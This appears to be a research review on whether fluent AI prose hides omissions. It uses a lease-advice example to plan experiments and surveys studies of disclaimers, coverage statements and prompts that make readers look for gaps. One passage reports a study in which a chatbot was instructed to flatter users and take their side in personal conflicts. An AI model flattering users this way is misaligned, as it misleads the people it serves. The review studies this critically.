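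Chen and colleagues had planned to use reading ease as their measure of fluency. When they inspected the answers, before looking at any ratings, they found that 12.9% stopped mid-sentence because the models had hit a length limit. Others repeated themselves or invented the user's next message. The researchers switched to a coherence score that counts these three defects. Of the 12 text features measured, this score had the strongest link with how well written and coherent people found an answer, but the link was weak (standardised coefficient of 0.09).

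That score suits a large collection of answers, some of them broken, but it would not separate the four versions in the lease experiment, which would all have complete sentences and no repetition. Truncation also removes content, so the score partly reflects coverage as well as polish.

A rating prompt from Anand and colleagues comes closer to what the experiment needs. A model judge must rate fluency from 1 to 5 and ignore relevance, accuracy, informativeness and length. Headings and lists don't count as faults. The judge must also ignore whether a text sounds formal or "polished", which here refers to tone. A text gets 5 if it reads naturally throughout, and 3 if readers can understand it but have to slow down or reread in places. Scores of 5 and 3 are sensible targets for the two lease versions, because a plain version rated below 3 might be too hard to understand.

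The model judge's ratings still need to be checked against human ratings. One of the researchers rated 60 pairs of texts without knowing which system had written each. Ordinary chat models beat untuned ones by 0.86 points in the human ratings and 1.69 in the judge's, so a gap that is large in a model judge's ratings may seem modest to a reader.

Readers can also compare two texts directly. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) asked people which text in each pair was easier to read, and they chose the human-written one only about 30% of the time. Such comparisons measure processing fluency, which the psychological account of polish depends on. People who compare the texts shouldn't take part in the main experiment, since the comparison would show them what the experiment is about.

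### Ways to measure what readers believe

The most direct question is "Of everything a tenant in your position should check before signing, what percentage does this answer include?" It must be asked separately from whether the answer is clear or trustworthy. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) used separate questions about clear language, necessary information and persuasiveness, but it compared articles by different writers rather than the same facts in different prose.

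A weakness of percentages is that one tenant may picture ten things to check and another thirty. Many will have no list in mind, so a reader who says 85% may mean only "most of it".

Asking people to name what is missing avoids vague numbers. A reader of the half answer who writes "what happens if my roommate doesn't pay" has found a real gap, and researchers can score the replies against the reference list. But a reader who writes nothing may think the answer is complete or may not know enough to say what it lacks. The measure therefore works better for housing advisers than for first-time tenants.

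Researchers can also measure whether people search further. After reading the answer, participants could open a second guide or go straight to a sample lease, where they would earn a bonus for each problem clause they found. The bonus gives them a reason to keep reading when they suspect a gap. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used a similar incentive, paying 25 cents for each correct judgment of an AI answer plus a base payment of 3 dollars. Further search is the outcome that matters most to the tenant, but people also stop because they are bored or in a hurry.

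### How the question changes the answer

Asking about gaps can make people look for them. Asking what percentage complete an answer is implies that the figure could be below 100, so a reader who hadn't thought about completeness starts to wonder what the answer left out.

Asking readers for a percentage first could hide the effect of polish. Readers of the clumsy half answer may already be suspicious, so the question would mostly affect readers of the polished one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the question 30% of people open the second guide after the clumsy answer and 10% after the polished one. With the question, the figures might become 35% and 28%, which would reduce the measured effect of polish from 20 percentage points to 7.

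Each participant should therefore first choose whether to search, then give a percentage, and finally name missing points. That order is enough for one topic. With several topics, a question about the lease would make readers warier of the next answer, so it is better to have one group that only makes the choice and another that only gives estimates. In the estimating group, the first topic is the least affected and worth analysing separately.

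### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Readers give these average estimates of coverage, in percent:

| | Full answer (actual coverage 100) | Half answer (actual coverage 50) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 88 | 84 | 4 |
| Plain | 80 | 68 | 12 |

At half coverage, polish raises readers' estimate from 68 to 84, or 16 points. Readers overestimate the plain half answer by 18 points and the polished one by 34, so more than half of the error on the polished answer would have occurred without the polish.

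The last column shows how much readers lower their estimates when half the content is missing. They should lower them by 50 points, but they lower them by 12 when the prose is plain and by only 4 when it is polished.

That drop from 12 to 4 matters more than average trust or average perceived coverage. Polish raises the average coverage estimate from 74 to 86, but part of that increase makes the estimates more accurate, because readers underestimate the full answer by 20 points when it is plain and by 12 when it is polished.

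Now suppose the polished full answer had scored 92 and the polished half answer 80. The average would still be 86, but the gap would be 12 points, the same as with plain prose. Polish would still make readers overestimate how much the half answer covered. But they could correct for that by trusting every polished answer a little less, and they could still tell a full answer from a half one as well as before. With scores of 88 and 84, that correction would help much less, because the two answers seem nearly the same.

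If individual estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points, a random reader of the plain full answer gives a higher estimate than a random reader of the plain half answer 66% of the time. For the polished pair, the figure is 56%, and chance would give 50%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* allowed a similar comparison by showing each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. If every answer had been wrong, the researchers couldn't have distinguished misplaced trust from trust in general.

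The scale's upper limit of 100 can produce a false result, however. If a polished half answer already scores near 100, a polished full answer can't score much higher, so sensitivity might fall only because of the limit. Comparing answers that cover 80% and 40% would leave more room for the scores to differ, and search choices would provide a check that doesn't rely on the scale.

### How many readers, topics and experts

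The fall in sensitivity from 12 points to 4 is an *interaction*, meaning the effect of coverage depends on polish. Estimating an interaction takes a large sample because the estimate combines the random error of all four averages. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) quotes a statistician who said that the variance of a two-way interaction estimate is four times that of a main effect estimate, such as the average effect of polish.

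To have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level, with the same standard deviation of 20, the number of readers per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 20² / 8² = 196

or 784 readers in all. Detecting the 12-point difference between the two plain answers would take only 44 readers per version, so the interaction needs about 4.5 times as many. This fits a rule of thumb from Data Colada, a blog on research methods. If a second condition makes an effect disappear, testing that change takes twice as many people per group as finding the effect did, and if the effect only drops by 70%, it takes four times as many.

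A yes-or-no outcome, such as whether readers search further, can require even more readers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% search further after the plain half answer and 25% after the plain full answer, compared with 20% after the polished half answer and 15% after the polished full answer. A similar calculation gives 561 readers per version, or 2,244 in total.

Researchers can gain statistical power without recruiting more people by showing each reader several answers. Sommet, Weissman and colleagues (2022), in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, found in simulations that a mixed design, where one factor varies between people and the other within each person, raised power by 75%. In this test, each reader would see only polished or only plain prose, with full answers on some topics and half answers on others. Showing the same reader both kinds of prose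 might exaggerate the effect of polish, because ease of reading may affect belief mainly when readers can compare easier text with harder text.

The experiment needs several topics. With only the lease, 784 readers would give a precise result about just four texts, and the plain version might happen to contain a phrase that hints at something missing. Suppose the interaction varies across topics with a standard deviation of 6 points. That variation alone gives the average a standard error of 3 points with four topics and 1.5 points with 16, and adding readers won't reduce it. The topics should also differ in how much ordinary people know about them, such as packing for a camping trip and appealing a tax decision.

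The test should include experts as well as lay readers. Polish might matter less to a housing adviser, who can notice that an answer leaves out roommates however well it is written. It might also matter more, if clumsy writing prompts the adviser to look for gaps.

Testing whether polish affects tenants and experts differently would take a very large sample. In Data Colada's example, a study that needs 100 people to find a simple effect needs 400 to show that a second factor removes it, and 1,600 if a third factor is involved. Reporting each group's result with its margin of error is more realistic. If the effect is significant for tenants but not for experts, that doesn't show that experts are unaffected by polish, because the pattern could easily arise by chance when the group of experts is small.

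### Results that would count against the claim

Researchers should decide before the experiment which results would count against the claim, because almost any pattern can seem to support it afterwards.

Equal estimates for the polished and plain half answers would be the clearest evidence against an effect of polish. If both averaged 84, readers would still overestimate coverage by 34 points, but neglect of missing information would be enough to explain that. With 196 readers per version, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points either way, so the experiment could rule out an effect close to 16 points.

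If polish raised the estimates for full and half answers equally, it would still mislead readers about half answers, but it would not support the stronger claim that polish hides the gap between the two. The margin on the interaction would be 5.6 points, so the test could miss a small loss of sensitivity.

Readers might judge the plain half answer more complete than the polished one, perhaps because rough prose looks like an expert's notes. That result would contradict the claim that polish makes answers seem more complete. It would also mean that a developer who made answers clumsier to warn readers would make them more likely to mistake a half answer for a complete one.

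Estimates could also rise while search stayed the same, which would mean that polish changes people's beliefs but not their behavior, at least in this task.

If readers don't find the polished version easier to read, or if they misunderstand the plain one, the texts were unsuitable. The result is then not evidence for or against the claim, and the researchers need to write new texts.

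## What disclaimers and coverage statements change

Researchers could also use the full and half answers about leases to test remedies, of which the easiest to add is a notice beside the answer. Notices differ in how much they tell the reader. A disclaimer warns in general terms that an answer may be wrong or limited. An explanation of a specific risk describes one way answers tend to go wrong, and sometimes why. A coverage statement describes what the model did and did not examine or include in this particular answer.

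| Notice | Example for the lease answer | What the tenant learns |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes." | Any answer may have something wrong with it |
| Explanation of a specific risk | "Answers about leases often leave out problems between roommates, because the model doesn't check them against a full list." | What kind of gap to look for |
| Coverage statement | "I checked three sources and did not look at local law." | Where this answer has a gap |

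A coverage statement could also give the date of the search or name a point of view that the answer leaves out, such as the landlord's.

Chatbots mostly show disclaimers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the warning quoted in its title as typical of general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Such a notice may not help much with omissions, since the students who had a similar warning still badly underestimated the missing causes of car trouble.

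A coverage statement is more specific, but it can be incomplete too. The one in the table mentions local law but not roommates. A tenant who reads it could reasonably conclude that only local law is missing, just as they might have assumed that the six points were the whole list.

### What counts as success

A notice works if it makes readers better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. Making them trust every answer less is a different result. Suppose, as before, that readers put the coverage of a polished full answer at 88% and that of a polished half answer at 84%. Two notices could then change these invented estimates as follows:

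| | Full answer (actual coverage 100) | Half answer (actual coverage 50) | Difference | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 88 | 84 | 4 | 23 |
| Notice that lowers every estimate | 68 | 64 | 4 | 23 |
| Notice that exposes the gap | 88 | 60 | 28 | 11 |

The notice that lowers every estimate doesn't change readers' average error. It cuts their overestimate for the half answer from 34 points to 14, but they now underestimate the full answer by 32 points. Testing only half answers would therefore make the notice look like a success. With the notice, readers would take a complete answer to the legal clinic nearly as often as an incomplete one.

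### A standing disclaimer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) measured something close to this, but for right and wrong advice instead of complete and incomplete answers. The researchers gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose chickpeas or jellybeans they had to count by eye. Participants answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers deliberately mixed good advice with bad.

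One group saw the advice alone. Another saw it with a standing disclaimer that they should verify the information because the model "may not have complete information about your context". A third group saw the advice with low-confidence words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer.

These are the results for LSAT questions where the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

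| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed. Highlighting and withholding the answer also made people reject more wrong advice, but they seemed to reject more right advice too.

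The disclaimer helped much less with the jar estimates. When the advice would have improved their estimate, 74% of people with the disclaimer moved more than halfway towards it, compared with 80% of those without. When the advice wouldn't have helped, the figures were 53% and 61%. None of these differences was statistically significant. If they are real, the disclaimer made people slightly warier of all advice but hardly better at telling good advice from bad.

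The LSAT result is encouraging but fragile. Each version had about 100 participants, who each answered only two LSAT questions, and the p-value was 0.04 in a study that made many comparisons. The disclaimer didn't significantly change how many questions people got right in the end. GPT-4o is also an old model, but this matters less because the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong. A bigger problem with applying the result to the tenant is that participants had already worked through each question, so a reminder to verify could prompt them to compare the advice with their own reasoning, which a tenant without a list can't do.

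In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people, mostly young and highly educated, to rate short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine or AI. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, one in small type at the end, one in bold at the end, or a banner at the top. For the AI paragraphs, the disclaimer warned that the information "may be inaccurate or incomplete". Some paragraphs also included persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". Participants gave 378 ratings in total.

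Placement made no significant difference to how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.23 for small type, 3.40 for bold, 3.26 for the banner, and 3.12 for paragraphs with no disclaimer. People can't have been influenced by a disclaimer they never saw, so the question evidently measured something else, perhaps their opinion of disclaimers in general.

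The paper's data don't support its subtitle, *How AI Disclaimers Create Overconfidence in High-Stakes Decisions*. Trust was fairly high, averaging 3.94 out of 5, but Todkar doesn't compare trust in paragraphs with and without a disclaimer. The claim would need at least that comparison, along with evidence that the paragraphs deserved less trust than people gave them. The idea that disclaimers raise confidence comes from participants' written comments.

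### Explaining a specific risk

Zhou and colleagues tested whether telling people more would work better, in a preregistered experiment with 500 participants in the United States. A baseline group of 116 saw only the words "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first went through a series of cards. Each card named and explained a risk of language models, gave an example conversation about health and pointed out what was wrong with the model's reply. Some people got cards based on a general list of risks, and others got cards about risks in health. Two of the four versions also explained how the risks arise, for instance because models generate text from probabilities and can't reliably trace their sources.

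Everyone then read the same five conversations about health topics such as diabetes and arthritis, with answers written by GPT-5.2. Finally, they rated their trust in language models for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use them.

The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. Cards about health lowered it by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than general ones. Explaining how the risks arise made no significant difference. The cards didn't improve confidence in deciding when to rely on a model. It averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

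This experiment can't show whether the cards helped people judge answers better, because everyone saw the same answers and the researchers didn't vary their quality. Confidence is also an ambiguous measure of success. In the baseline group, people who did worst on a two-question test of AI knowledge trusted the models most and were surest about when to rely on them. The cards brought both of these people's ratings closer to those of people who knew more, which may be an improvement even though it lowered some people's confidence. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

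The cards' effect on trust depended on the use. They made language models less attractive relative to ordinary web search for medical questions and for help in living with a condition, but not for companionship. So people distinguished between tasks to some extent, but a tenant needs to distinguish between two answers to the same question.

The participants' comments suggest why more warnings didn't make them more confident. Many wrote that they would check important information, but they rarely wrote what they would check or how. Similarly, a tenant who learns that answers about leases can be incomplete still doesn't know to check the roommate clause until something points to it. One participant had thought some of the example replies were fine until they read on the card what was wrong with them, which is a reason to put the explanation next to the answer it applies to.

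People also had to do far more with the cards than they would with a product notice. They saw each card for five seconds, then answered questions about how important the risk was and whether they already knew about it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings short enough to use in a real chatbot. Their 2,610 participants discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. One read "This chatbot is AI, not human", another warned that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

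The plain banner had no detectable effect. The two specific warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made it seem a little less objective. But they did not reliably change how right people thought they had been in the conflict, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The estimates do not rule out a small benefit, a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right.

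This study tested flattery, which differs from omission, and it can't measure discrimination either because all the participants talked to a flattering chatbot. It does show that trust can fall while decisions stay much the same. A developer who adds a notice to the lease answer and sees trust drop therefore still doesn't know whether fewer tenants will sign without checking.

### Coverage statements

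Some users ask for coverage statements. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), one researcher said a tool was less useful for rigorous work because there was too little information about its database and coverage. When the tool added papers after a search, this researcher couldn't tell how it had chosen them. In *From keywords to semantics* (2025), people looking for datasets also wanted to know where a language model had searched and what its limitations were.

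No published experiment appears to test whether readers distinguish complete AI answers from incomplete ones better when the answers include a list of sources searched or a note about missing viewpoints. Even if readers want such statements, that doesn't show the statements would help.

The nearest test, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), had 316 people study charts that explained a model's predictions about applications for a higher credit card limit. One type of chart showed how much each factor had raised or lowered an applicant's score, but couldn't show how the score would change if a factor changed. The other type showed those changes, but not which factors had mattered most.

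One group of participants got only a chart and a brief note about what it showed. A second group could also question a chat assistant. If they asked for something the chart couldn't show, the assistant said so and explained why. For a third group, the assistant also supplied a different chart that answered the question.

Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without using the assistant. Six of the questions had no answer in the chart, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of these six that people recognised as unanswerable.

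| Type of chart | Brief note only | Assistant stated the limits | Assistant stated the limits and supplied another chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much each factor mattered | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| How the score would change | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With only a brief note, people mostly read answers into the chart that it didn't contain. Stating the limits helped considerably. For the first type of chart, it also raised accuracy on answerable questions from 67.6% to 79.2%, so people hadn't merely learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. This meets the definition of success, since they became better at distinguishing what the chart covered from what it didn't. For the second type of chart, Xuan and colleagues report a significant gain on answerable questions only when the assistant also supplied another chart.

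Stating the limits even made the first type of chart seem less complete. People who had heard about its limits rated the same chart as less detailed than people who had read only the note did. Ratings of the second type of chart showed no such difference.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice. People with the assistant had to ask it at least ten questions, and they spent five to six minutes longer on the study.

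The results may not carry over fully to written answers. A type of chart always has the same limits, which the researchers had written down for the assistant in advance, whereas an answer about a lease leaves out different things each time. The assistant also stated a limit only when somebody asked for something beyond it. A tenant who has never thought about a roommate's unpaid rent won't ask about it, so a coverage statement would have to raise the subject unprompted.

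The benefit of supplying what is missing is the part most likely to carry over. For example, the disclaimer "I did not look at local law" would probably be more useful with a link to the city's guide for tenants.

### How notices fail

Readers may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and suspect that disclaimers work best for new or occasional users. Their participants saw the disclaimer only four times, so the good result on the LSAT questions may not last. Todkar argues that people already overlook banners on AI content, because the banner's average influence on the AI paragraphs was 3.11, compared with 3.12 for no disclaimer. A difference of 0.01 isn't evidence for that claim, and the study didn't record where people looked. A coverage statement might hold attention longer because its wording changes with each answer, but nobody seems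 to have tested that.

A notice can also lower belief in both right and wrong answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer, which was either right or wrong. For example, the right answer about a snake plant advised watering it sparingly, and the wrong one advised watering it every day. Many answers also carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence. One low-confidence sentence, "not all the sources I checked agree on this information", resembled a coverage statement.

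People who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, against 3.62 for low confidence, and the effect didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The researchers had attached these signs without regard to whether the answer was right, so the signs couldn't help anyone judge it. Wording matched to the model's own confidence avoids this problem for errors but does little for omissions.

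A disclaimer that appears under every answer is just as uninformative about any particular answer. It can improve readers' judgment only by prompting them to check, as it may have done with the LSAT questions.

Notices may also make the system seem more honest or careful. One of Todkar's participants felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people about possible designs. One took a low-confidence label as a sign that the company was at least trying to be open. Another assumed that high confidence meant the system had "double-checked", so they didn't need to. A third said links made it seem as if the system "actually went in and did research".

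So few comments can't show how common these reactions are, but the reactions are a particular worry for coverage statements. "I checked three sources" is meant to show the tenant how little the model looked at, but a tenant might easily read it as proof of thorough work. A developer should test the wording on incomplete answers before assuming it makes people more careful.

Finally, the model may not detect its own omissions. Models have trouble finding omissions in other texts, and a model that overlooked roommates in the answer may overlook them again in the coverage statement.

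In *SeekerGym*, Kim and colleagues tested whether models could estimate how much they had missed. Each model searched for a document's passages and then estimated what share it had found. The estimates were biased in ways that differed between models, and larger reasoning models needed the least correction. To correct the estimates, the researchers gave each model partial collections whose true completeness they knew and recorded how far off its estimates were. They used these errors to calculate a margin wide enough to contain the true share 90% of the time.

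If the margin is 25 percentage points and the model estimates that it has found 70% of the material, the system can report that it has probably found between 45% and 95%. That is honest, but it does little to help the tenant decide whether to keep looking, and it doesn't show where to look. The method also needs documents whose full contents are known, and no such document exists for most questions about leases.

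A system can more easily report what it searched and when, because ordinary software can log this without relying on the model. But the log covers only the research, and the answer may leave out much of what the research found, as the reports that Huang and colleagues examined did. A tenant who reads "I checked three guides for renters" may assume that the answer includes everything important in those guides.

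To describe the answer itself, a system could list the points that matter before writing and then check the finished answer against them, as in the list-then-check method for clinical notes. It could then add "This answer does not cover a roommate's unpaid rent or how to end the lease early". The tenant would know what to look up, as long as the list included those points and the check found them missing.

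## Prompts and interfaces that make readers look for gaps

Other remedies give the reader something to do, such as answering a question, weighing a critique or comparing the model's answer with a list. They might work where a disclaimer fails, because someone who tries to answer "What might be missing?" has to think about content that isn't on the page. But a tenant who doesn't know what an answer about leases should contain may not be able to answer that question.

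### Questions during a search

A metacognitive prompt is a question that makes readers examine their own understanding. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* tested five kinds in a study of 40 students at the University of Texas at Austin. The students used Perplexity for up to 25 minutes to research how AI is affecting education and took notes for an essay. Half received prompts. A researcher watched over Zoom and sent each prompt by hand, although the instructions said the system generated them.

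| When the prompt appeared | What it asked |
|---|---|
| At the start | "Think about the qualities you want Perplexity's responses to have." |
| After an answer | Whether the answer matched expectations or contained anything unexpected |
| During a pause | Whether anything was unclear, with a suggestion to open the sources or ask a follow-up |
| When the student focused on one viewpoint | "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" |
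| Near the end | "Write a summary of the main points you have learned about this topic." |

Students with prompts searched for 4.90 topics on average, compared with 2.60 for students without them. They also entered more queries (6.20 against 4.25), though this difference just missed statistical significance. Among students with prompts, 80% pursued an idea through follow-up questions, compared with 50% of those without. Students with prompts also opened one more source on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

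The scoring probably explains part of the difference in topics. The researchers counted advantages and disadvantages as two topics, so a student who asked about disadvantages after the prompt on missing perspectives gained a topic. Several students did roughly that, including one who realised that their notes were all positive because Perplexity's answer had been, and asked for the negatives. This filled a real gap, but one that was easy to think of, since most debates have another side. The same prompt might lead a tenant to consider the landlord's point of view, but probably not a roommate's unpaid rent.

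Six of the 20 students without prompts finished within ten minutes, compared with one of the 20 who had prompts. In groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 9% of the time. Four of the six had entered only the assigned question. When the researchers asked why they had stopped, these early finishers overestimated how close the first answer had brought them to a full understanding.

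A few students stopped early despite the prompts. One saw no need to open a source because the answer was "very general, so it looked more truthful than misinformation". Readers may therefore leave an answer unchecked because it is vague, regardless of how fluent it is.

In *MetaCues*, Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) automated the prompts and tested them on 146 people. Participants researched either whether to ban social media for under-16s or whether to allow music during school exams. After the first few minutes, the software produced a new prompt every two and a half minutes, and it adapted some prompts to what the person had done. For example, it suggested opening a source to participants who hadn't opened one, and showed "Great job engaging with the sources!" to those who had.

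The researchers measured how widely people searched by turning each query into a set of numbers representing its meaning and calculating how far each person's queries lay from that person's average. On the music question, this distance was 0.34 with prompts and 0.28 without. On the social media question, it was 0.26 with prompts and 0.23 without, which was not a significant difference. The prompts didn't significantly change the number of queries, the number of sources opened or the time spent on either topic.

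Singh and colleagues suggest that prompts help more when people know less about a topic and have weaker opinions, in which case prompts might work well for tenants. The evidence is thin, because the music result was only just significant (p = 0.045) and the researchers didn't test whether the effect differed between the topics.

People who saw the prompts were also more confident in their final opinions, and the praise may have contributed. The researchers have not yet reported the results of the test they gave participants afterwards, so it is unclear whether that confidence was justified. A tenant who has answered six prompts could feel thorough and still be missing the same four points, in which case the prompts would have worsened the overestimate they were meant to correct.

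### An assistant that asks instead of answering

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave 261 people a yes-or-no health question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One group had ordinary search results. Another also saw a deliberately wrong AI overview. A third had both, plus a chat assistant that asked how they would find and judge sources instead of answering the question.

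| | Links only | Links and wrong overview | Links, wrong overview and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Average number of queries | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Results opened, among people who opened any | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.62 |

The researchers had predicted that the assistant would improve accuracy and confidence and lead people to enter more queries and open more results. None of these effects appeared. People with the assistant answered correctly nine percentage points more often than people with the wrong overview alone, but a rough calculation from the percentages suggests that this difference could easily be due to chance.

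The assistant may have led people to open fewer sources. Bink and colleagues report no significant difference in the number of results opened, but their averages appear to leave out everyone who opened none. Including those people gives about 1.7 results opened per person with links only, 1.2 with the overview and 0.7 with the assistant. Most people talked to the assistant before they searched, and many then seem to have had little patience left for reading.

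Participants who opened at least one result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. This fits the idea that checking a source helps, but participants chose whether to open results, and the group that opened them most often had no wrong overview to mislead it.

One participant told the assistant, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". A tenant could fairly give the same reply when a prompt asks what an answer has left out.

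### Critiques beside each suggestion

A more specific approach is to attach a criticism to each AI suggestion. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, call these criticisms "provocations". They had 24 people use an AI tool to shortlist either charities for a grant or films for a family evening. The tool suggested criteria, and for half the participants each criterion came with a short criticism in a yellow box. One was that a criterion might exclude grants that help children indirectly.

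The critiques did not significantly change how varied the shortlists were, how many actions people took, or their overall scores for reflection and trust. With 12 people per group, the study had only a 47% chance of detecting even a large effect, so these null results are weak evidence that the critiques had no effect.

Four questions did show significant differences, some of them worrying. People who saw critiques agreed less that they had considered whether the AI could be wrong (3.08 on average, against 4.08), and agreed more that the system "provides security". They also agreed less that they needed to understand the data, and less that they needed to understand its subject, to do the task. The researchers think the critiques may have helped people with an unfamiliar subject, but may also have encouraged them to rely on the critiques too much. Because there were dozens of questions, these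 four differences may be due to chance, though the answers about security do resemble the comments from people who found an AI more trustworthy because it carried a disclaimer.

The interviews were more favourable. One participant read in a critique that a new charity may not have had time to build a track record, which they hadn't considered. This kind of omission matters to the tenant, and the critique worked because it stated the missing point.

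Other critiques were redundant, such as one that advised considering the films' age ratings, which were already among the criteria. One participant said the text could look like "legal jargon fluff" and admitted they were used to ignoring such warnings. Drosos and colleagues recommend making critiques look less like alerts and more like part of the tool.

Another participant would have wanted to recheck the whole list in case there was "something the AI didn't ask me". That worry is justified, because a critique, like a coverage statement, can miss the same things the answer missed.

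### Working alone first

Readers could also do some thinking before they see any answer. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read a set of documents and write an essay defending a decision. People had either 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a language model for the first third of the task, the last third, all of it or none of it.

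People who started without the model wrote better essays than people who had it from the start when they had 30 minutes, but worse ones when they had 10. The scoring depends mainly on the number and quality of the arguments people combine from the documents, so it measures something closer to coverage than most outcomes in this field do. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so they might not have noticed what they gained or lost.

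The participants had documents to work from, whereas a tenant thinking alone about leases has only memory and common sense. Forming a view first also doesn't always protect people enough. Radiologists who read an image before seeing a wrong AI result abandoned correct judgments almost as often as those who saw the result first.

### Showing what is missing

An interface can also compare an answer with the source papers for the reader. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents one for researchers who question a chatbot about scientific papers. A panel beside each answer lists the relevant claims from the papers, with those the answer includes in teal and those it omits in red. A bar shows the share of claims included, which is the coverage formula with equal weights and a model-generated list of claims.

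Twenty-six NASA researchers did one task with this interface and another with an ordinary one that showed only the source passages. Their trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with the list of claims and 4.22 without it. But they edited a model-written draft about equally little with both interfaces. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the drafts scored 0.75 with the list and 0.73 without it.

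The red cards may still have been useful. They described gaps in the chatbot's answers, but the researchers measured changes to a separate draft, and they counted changed words whether or not anyone had added a missing claim.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built software that learned from 5,000 hospital stays which parts of a patient's notes doctors tend to include in their own summaries. The software flags similar material that a model's summary leaves out. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 summaries, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as important omissions. When a general-purpose model judged importance instead, the average was 3.3. So people can often recognise an omission once it is pointed out. The study didn't measure how many omissions the clinicians would have found without the flags.

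*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a similar interface for lawyers. The interface shows two AI summaries side by side, marks the facts that only one of them includes, and lists the facts from the deposition that both leave out.

Placing opposing sources beside an answer is harder to get right. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) reports an experiment on four ways of displaying citations in AI search, in which only a sidebar next to the answer made people agree more with claims about the topic. The experiment did not vary whether the sources disagreed with the answer, so it did not test the effect of opposing sources, but it raises the concern that a source beside an answer may look like an endorsement.

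Readers may also ignore opposing sources in plain view. In the health experiment, search results with a yes answer in the preview text were about twice as common as those with a no. Of the first clicks on results with a clear yes or no answer, 96.9% went to a yes.

A model could write the opposing case itself. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites a study in which explanations for both sides reduced reliance on wrong explanations, though the model often wrote poor counterarguments. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also predicts that a case for and against a claim would reduce overreliance but not eliminate it.

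None of these experiments gave readers an answer with known omissions and counted how many omissions they found with and without help. The half answers about leases would suit such a test. Some readers would get a prompt or a list of missing points, and others would get no help.

### Time and annoyance

The student searches lasted 18.2 minutes on average with prompts and 16.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Interruption was a bigger problem than the added time. Some students ignored prompts that appeared while they were writing, and one asked Perplexity to write the requested summary.

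Conversations with the questioning assistant lasted about three minutes, in a study the researchers had expected to take seven. Some people enjoyed being made to think, but one called the experience "tedious and time consuming", and others wanted the option of a straight answer.

The list of included and omitted claims took about 90 seconds to appear after a new question. One of the NASA researchers found the system "excruciatingly slow", and participants rated it less usable than the ordinary interface (4.48 against 5.05). Over half the participants mentioned a lack of time, which may be one reason that lower trust didn't lead to more editing.

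Three minutes is worth spending before signing a year's lease, but not on a question about boiling eggs. Participants in the shortlisting study similarly said they would think harder about a grant than about a film. Developers would do better to reserve these remedies for questions where an omission could have serious consequences, which should also make people less likely to ignore them.

### A procedure for one reader

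A tenant can use parts of these remedies without any special software. The aim is to end up with the names of particular points to look for, because a general intention to be careful doesn't supply any. Here is how it might go with the lease answer, which covers points 1 to 6 of the ten:

1. Before reading the answer, write down what it should cover. The tenant spends two minutes and writes "total cost, subletting, leaving early".
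2. Compare these notes with the answer. It covers the total cost and subletting, but not how to end the lease early (point 9).
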